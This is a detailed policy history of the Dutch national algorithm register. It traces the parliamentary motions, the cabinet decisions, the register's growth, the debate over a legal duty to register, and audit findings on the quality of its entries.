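On 28 October 2021, during the debate on the interior ministry's budget, Laurens Dassen of Volt, Leijten and colleagues (2021) asked the government, in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, to make public bodies use "the algorithm register announced by the government". This wording treated the register as already decided, but the government's letters had promised only a study and a trial. A minister may have gone further in debate.

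Klaver wanted transparency so that anyone could look for discrimination, whereas Dassen argued that it would help people check decisions about themselves and understand the logic behind them. A general description of an algorithm is of limited use for Dassen's purpose because it does not show whether the algorithm was used in a person's case or how it affected the result.

The House adopted the motion at its next sitting, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen Begroting Binnenlandse Zaken 2022*. The VVD and CDA, which had voted for a register in January, opposed making it compulsory. The PVV, which had voted against the register in January, now voted in favour. Coalition parties D66 and ChristenUnie supported both motions. By then, parliament disagreed less about whether to have a register than about whether to force public bodies to fill it.

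In October 2022 the cabinet promised to require government organisations to draw up a register of at least their high-risk algorithms. It was also working on a central place where people could find the information. Klaver had asked for a description of the algorithms the government uses, without limiting the request to high-risk ones.

### The coalition agreement

The four parties of the outgoing coalition presented a new coalition agreement on 15 December 2021, the basis for the Rutte IV cabinet. The agreement announced checks on algorithms for "transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness" and an algorithm supervisor to oversee these checks, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022).

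The wording closely resembles that of a motion all four parties had voted down about six weeks earlier. *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Den Haan and Simons, 2021), introduced in the October budget debate, called for checks on the same three points and a stronger watchdog role for existing supervisors. The negotiators may have borrowed from it, though the similarity does not prove this. The ministry later described the motion as relevant to the supervisor's origin.

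The coalition agreement does not appear to have promised a register. In its letter on the launch in December 2022, the cabinet traced the register to the Klaver and Dassen motions. It cited the agreement separately, for the plan to require by law that algorithms be checked for discrimination and arbitrariness, and called transparency an important condition for such checks. If the agreement had promised a register, the cabinet would have had good reason to mention it there. The request for a register came from parliament, and the agreement gave the new cabinet another reason to build it.

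### An algorithm supervisor without new powers

The agreement's budget allocated the funding for the algorithm supervisor to the data protection authority, with €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. The interior ministry began exploring the supervisor's tasks in the spring of 2022. It hired a consultancy to develop scenarios, brought nine supervisory bodies together in October and held four sessions with experts in November.

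Many of the experts thought that no single body could supervise all algorithms, because checking one requires knowledge of the field where it is used, such as health care or the capital markets. They preferred a supervisor that would help existing bodies work together. Few supported an expensive new database, or a new complaints desk when citizens already had so many.

From January 2023, the data protection authority would therefore look for risks that cut across sectors, improve cooperation between supervisors and work with them on a common interpretation of the rules. It could already impose fines when an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully, but the new role brought no extra powers at first. The ministry would consider them later because they might require legislation. This was considerably less than the legal checks the coalition had promised, and less than the supervisor Middendorp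 had proposed in 2019, which would have enforced regular reporting.

The experts also pointed out that citizens see only the outcome of a decision and not the algorithm behind it, so organisations have to make their use of algorithms visible. They welcomed the public register as a possible tool for supervision, but what the algorithm supervisor would do with it still had to be discussed.

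## How the ministry built the register, and what it has delivered

Alexandra van Huffelen became state secretary for digitalisation at the interior ministry when the Rutte IV cabinet took office in January 2022. She had been responsible for benefits at the finance ministry, and weeks earlier she had sent parliament her account of the risk classification model. In her new post, she had to carry out the Klaver and Dassen motions.

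She promised to do so in a letter dated 7 October 2022 (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). She also asked public bodies to publish the algorithms that auditors had recently examined, if possible before the end of the year. She mainly meant nine algorithms that the Court of Audit, which audits central government, had tested that spring. Computable reported that only three had met all the court's requirements. The other six carried risks ranging from poor checks on performance to bias and data leaks.

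### The fields and where they came from

The register needed a metadata standard, a fixed list of fields that every organisation fills in to describe an algorithm. The ministry used one from an existing innovation project, the consortium "Publieke controle op algoritmes" (public control of algorithms). In the launch letter sent to parliament on 21 December (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022), Van Huffelen wrote that the standard drew on the Court of Audit's framework for assessing algorithms, several methods of impact assessment, and existing registers. Amsterdam's was the only register she named, and she did not specify which fields came from it.

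Papers that the Provincie Zuid-Holland (2022) later released include a list of 35 fields. Many cover what outsiders could not find out about SyRI or the childcare benefit model, such as the source data, methods, risks, role of human staff and way to object. But only nine fields have an asterisk, which usually marks a required field. Most of the nine are administrative, such as the name, department and contact address, and the only descriptive one is a short summary. Purpose and source data, two of the three things Klaver had asked for, have no asterisk, so if the asterisks have their usual meaning, an organisation could complete an entry without either.

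### Which algorithms have "impact"?

Van Huffelen also set up a national working group of public bodies, which first met on 31 October. The participants included ministries, the Employee Insurance Agency, the land registry, several provinces, and cities such as Rotterdam and The Hague. Nearly all said they wanted a register for the sake of transparency. The National Office for Identity Data, one of the bodies whose algorithm the Court of Audit had faulted, added that it had promised the state secretary a register. The Employee Insurance Agency planned to start with algorithms it had already listed in response to journalists' freedom of information request.

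Government bodies had different ideas about what to publish. Rotterdam wanted to list all its algorithms internally but publish only the high-risk ones. The Hague wanted to cover every algorithm that affected citizens but publish only the metadata. One ministry asked whether there was a clear definition of an algorithm.

On 14 November, 22 participants discussed which algorithms had enough impact to belong in the register. Their examples included a system that predicts whether people live together, so that officials can choose whom to investigate, and another that spots litter in camera images. The reasons they mentioned for leaving an algorithm out included national security, complexity and fear of public opinion.

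One participant criticised the draft EU AI Act for leaving out rule-based algorithms, because the childcare benefits scandal had arisen partly from "a rule-based algo in Excel". So at least one person who helped shape the register had the scandal in mind. However, that description does not fit the risk classification model, which learned from examples. The participant may have meant another tool or misremembered.

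### The launch

On 2 December Van Huffelen told her officials she wanted to send parliament a separate letter about the register before the Christmas recess. Their briefing note of 15 December, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Kamerbrief over het Algoritmeregister* (2022), shows that other ministries were cautious. At their request, the letter emphasised that the register was a first version and that decisions on the definition, scope and required information would follow in 2023. The register therefore opened before the government had decided which algorithms belonged in it.

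The note also shows that the request about the nine algorithms had only partly succeeded. Some organisations had published theirs. Others promised to do so soon but would miss the launch date because they wanted to take care over it. In the letter to parliament, Van Huffelen wrote more vaguely that information on some of the algorithms was available and that she expected more soon.

Staff had entered the data by hand, in consultation with the organisations concerned. The ministry planned to collect it automatically from local registers later, while organisations without their own register could publish directly on the national website. Each organisation remained responsible for the quality of its entries. Van Huffelen allowed exceptions where the law or another good reason prevented publication, for example in criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence.

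The register held 96 algorithms on 15 December and, by the ministry's later count, 109 at launch.

In the letter, Van Huffelen cited only the two motions and the coalition agreement as the register's origins. She did not mention the childcare benefits scandal or SyRI, and wrote only that the government was still often not open enough about algorithms. A reader would have to look up the Klaver motion, cited in the footnote, to find the link to the scandal.

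### One entry, two motions

An entry by the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate shows the kind of information the register offers. New care providers fill in a registration form, which goes to the inspectorate's NiZo system, where a decision tree helps staff decide which providers to look at first. The entry's summary, last changed in April 2026, labels the decision tree an "impactful algorithm" that is in use and mentions a DPIA, an assessment of the risks to personal data.

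This meets Klaver's request fairly well. Anyone can see that the algorithm exists, what it is for and that its data comes from a form. But a reader checking for discrimination would need to know which answers move a provider up the list, and the summary does not include them. The register has allowed such detail since at least July 2023, when Van Huffelen pointed to its fields for data and technical operation and the option to link to source code.

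The entry is less useful for Dassen's purpose. A care provider can learn from it that the inspectorate ranks newcomers, but not where the provider itself was ranked or why. Dassen also wanted to make the register compulsory, but no Dutch law required the inspectorate to publish this entry.

### From 109 entries to more than 1,400

MPs soon complained that the register was too empty. In a committee debate on 15 February 2023, the GroenLinks MP Bouchallikh said that central government had registered fewer than 30 algorithms, although the Court of Audit knew of at least 86 (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Algorithms for detecting fraud were among those missing. The CDA MP Slootweg found that many entries lacked a clear explanation of how the algorithm worked.

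Van Baarle and Kathmann (2023) described the same gap in a motion on 28 March, saying that ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit but only 28 were in the register. The figure of 28 apparently covers only central government, since the whole register held 109 algorithms at launch. Most of the early entries must therefore have come from other bodies, such as municipalities.

In June the broadcaster NOS ran a story calling the register a "wassen neus", a sham. Van Huffelen conceded much of the criticism in her 5 July reply to two MPs (Dekker-Abdulaziz, Azarkan and Van Huffelen, 2023). The register had 123 entries, only some of them complete, and about 400 visitors a week. The MPs had asked whether it should show, for instance, that nationality played a part in the foreign ministry's risk assessment of visa applicants. She agreed that it should show what data algorithms use,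 and said the data field had room for this.

She could not say how many high-risk algorithms central government used. Filling the register was supposed to provide that number. The register's later growth is hard to judge because nobody knows how many entries a full register would have.

| Date | Algorithms in the register |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | 96 |
| 21 December 2022 (launch) | 109 |
| End of June 2023 | 123 |
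| 1 January 2025 | 675 |
| 9 September 2025 | 1,000 (rounded) |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| April 2026 | 1,421 |

The last two figures come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026), which gives 1,110 descriptions for September 2025. The register gained about 65 descriptions a month from then until December, and fewer than 30 a month over the next four months. The faster growth came just before the end of 2025, when ministries had promised to have their high-risk AI systems registered. By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined, with an average of fewer than three algorithms each.

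Ministries moved at different speeds. The register gives priority to high-risk AI systems (category A) and impactful algorithms (category B), which can be much simpler. The health ministry (VWS) had finished publishing category A by mid-2025 but left most of category B for 2026. At the justice ministry (JenV), a project group had been helping organisations since 2023, partly by rewriting entries in plain Dutch. The education minister, Bruins, blamed delays on a shortage of IT staff, who also had to modernise old systems. He also had to correct an official report that said his ministry had a high-risk algorithm in the register, when it had none.

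### Why there is still no legal duty

In the launch letter, Van Huffelen expected the promised duty to register to take effect in 2024 at the earliest. The government first had to define which algorithms the duty would cover, and that depended partly on the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation. It also wanted to test whether public bodies could carry out the duty, and that test would not start before the last quarter of 2023.

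Van Huffelen explained the link with EU law in a July 2023 letter (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2023). The AI Act would create a European database of high-risk AI systems. The Netherlands could add few or no registration rules of its own for the companies that supply such systems, because the Act would set a maximum. It would have more room to regulate organisations that use the systems, such as government bodies, and national law could also cover simpler algorithms outside the Act. Van Huffelen wanted such rules because simple systems had also led to discrimination. But the exact boundary between the Act and national rules would be unclear until the Act's text was final. She thought an early bill would save no time and might burden public bodies with rules that soon changed.

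Her critics objected to the wait. In the February debate, Van Baarle complained that she kept talking about encouraging public bodies to register rather than obliging them to, and that she expected the AI Act to solve everything. He and Kathmann proposed a motion to make registration of all high-risk algorithms mandatory before the end of 2023, whatever the EU decided. Slootweg asked what supervisors could do if an organisation failed to register.

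By September 2025 the AI Act was in force, so this reason for waiting no longer applied. Van Huffelen's later successor, Eddie van Marum, still judged a legal duty "not (yet) opportune" in a letter from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). He pointed to the growing number of entries, the ministries' promises and greater awareness within government. He also planned to turn the Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules for using algorithms, into a standard that auditors could check. Organisations would account for their algorithms first to their own elected councils or boards, and then to the national supervisors.

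His officials had been blunter in June. In the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), they advised him that a legal duty would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. Van Marum did not mention these costs in his letter. (The two documents also disagree about when the register started: the officials put the launch in early 2023, and Van Marum in early 2022.)

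The figures partly support both sides. The register grew by almost half in the first eight months of 2025 without a law, which supports Van Marum. But it had gained only 14 entries in its first six months, when the ministry relied mainly on encouragement, and it later grew under pressure from further motions and fixed deadlines. Van Marum also wrote that complete and correct registration depended on solid supervision, so the voluntary route needs supervision too, which weakens the objection about cost.

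### What the auditors found

Van Marum had asked the Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal audit service, to examine the quality and completeness of the register's entries. The service also studied the Algorithm Framework. The ministry published both reports on its digital government website on 23 October 2026, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarised them for municipalities.

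The auditors looked at 37 register entries from ten central government organisations. Staff had almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but most of the substantive fields did not follow the register's own standard. In the considerations field, organisations listed almost only advantages. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, so the health inspectorate's entry, with its DPIA, is better than most in this respect. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

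Some algorithms may never be registered. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought from suppliers, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was also not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. In February 2023, Van Baarle had asked for an overview of algorithms whose development the government had outsourced.

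Thirty-seven entries are a small share of more than 1,400, and none came from a municipality or province. Van Marum had relied on the Algorithm Framework when he decided against a law, but six of the eight organisations in the study of the framework had barely heard of it beforehand. Staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex, and it paid less attention to automated risk selection than to AI.

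### Risk selection and the Benefits agency

The debate about algorithms began with risk selection, but central government has left registering many of its risk-selection tools until last. Its organisations have until the end of 2026 to register these tools, most of which count as impactful algorithms. In July, two state secretaries confirmed this deadline in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026). They added that organisations may leave out details of the selection criteria if fraudsters could misuse them. The State had used the same argument to defend keeping SyRI's indicators secret.

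By the same date, central government bodies must mention automated risk selection in their privacy statements. Parliament had gone further and asked that each person be notified whenever such a selection had led to a decision about them. That would come much closer to what Dassen wanted, but the cabinet is waiting for a study of algorithmic decisions and administrative law.

On 5 December 2026 the news agency ANP, citing de Volkskrant, reported that the Benefits agency was using an algorithm missing from the register (Dagblad010, *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme*, 2026). Since 2022 the agency has used the algorithm, "Persoonlijk begeleiden" (personal guidance), to identify parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. To help these parents avoid building up debts, the agency offers them a personal adviser, who helps them report changes in income or living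 situation in time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm.

However, the Court of Audit had found serious flaws in May 2025. Colleagues who investigate abuse could also read advisers' notes of their conversations with parents, and the Court worried that the agency could use what parents had shared for supervision or fraud detection. A register entry could tell parents about the algorithm before they accept the offer, but to protect them from this use of the notes, the agency would also have to block investigators' access. It is unclear whether the agency regards the algorithm as a risk-selection tool. If so, the agency has until the end of December to register it.
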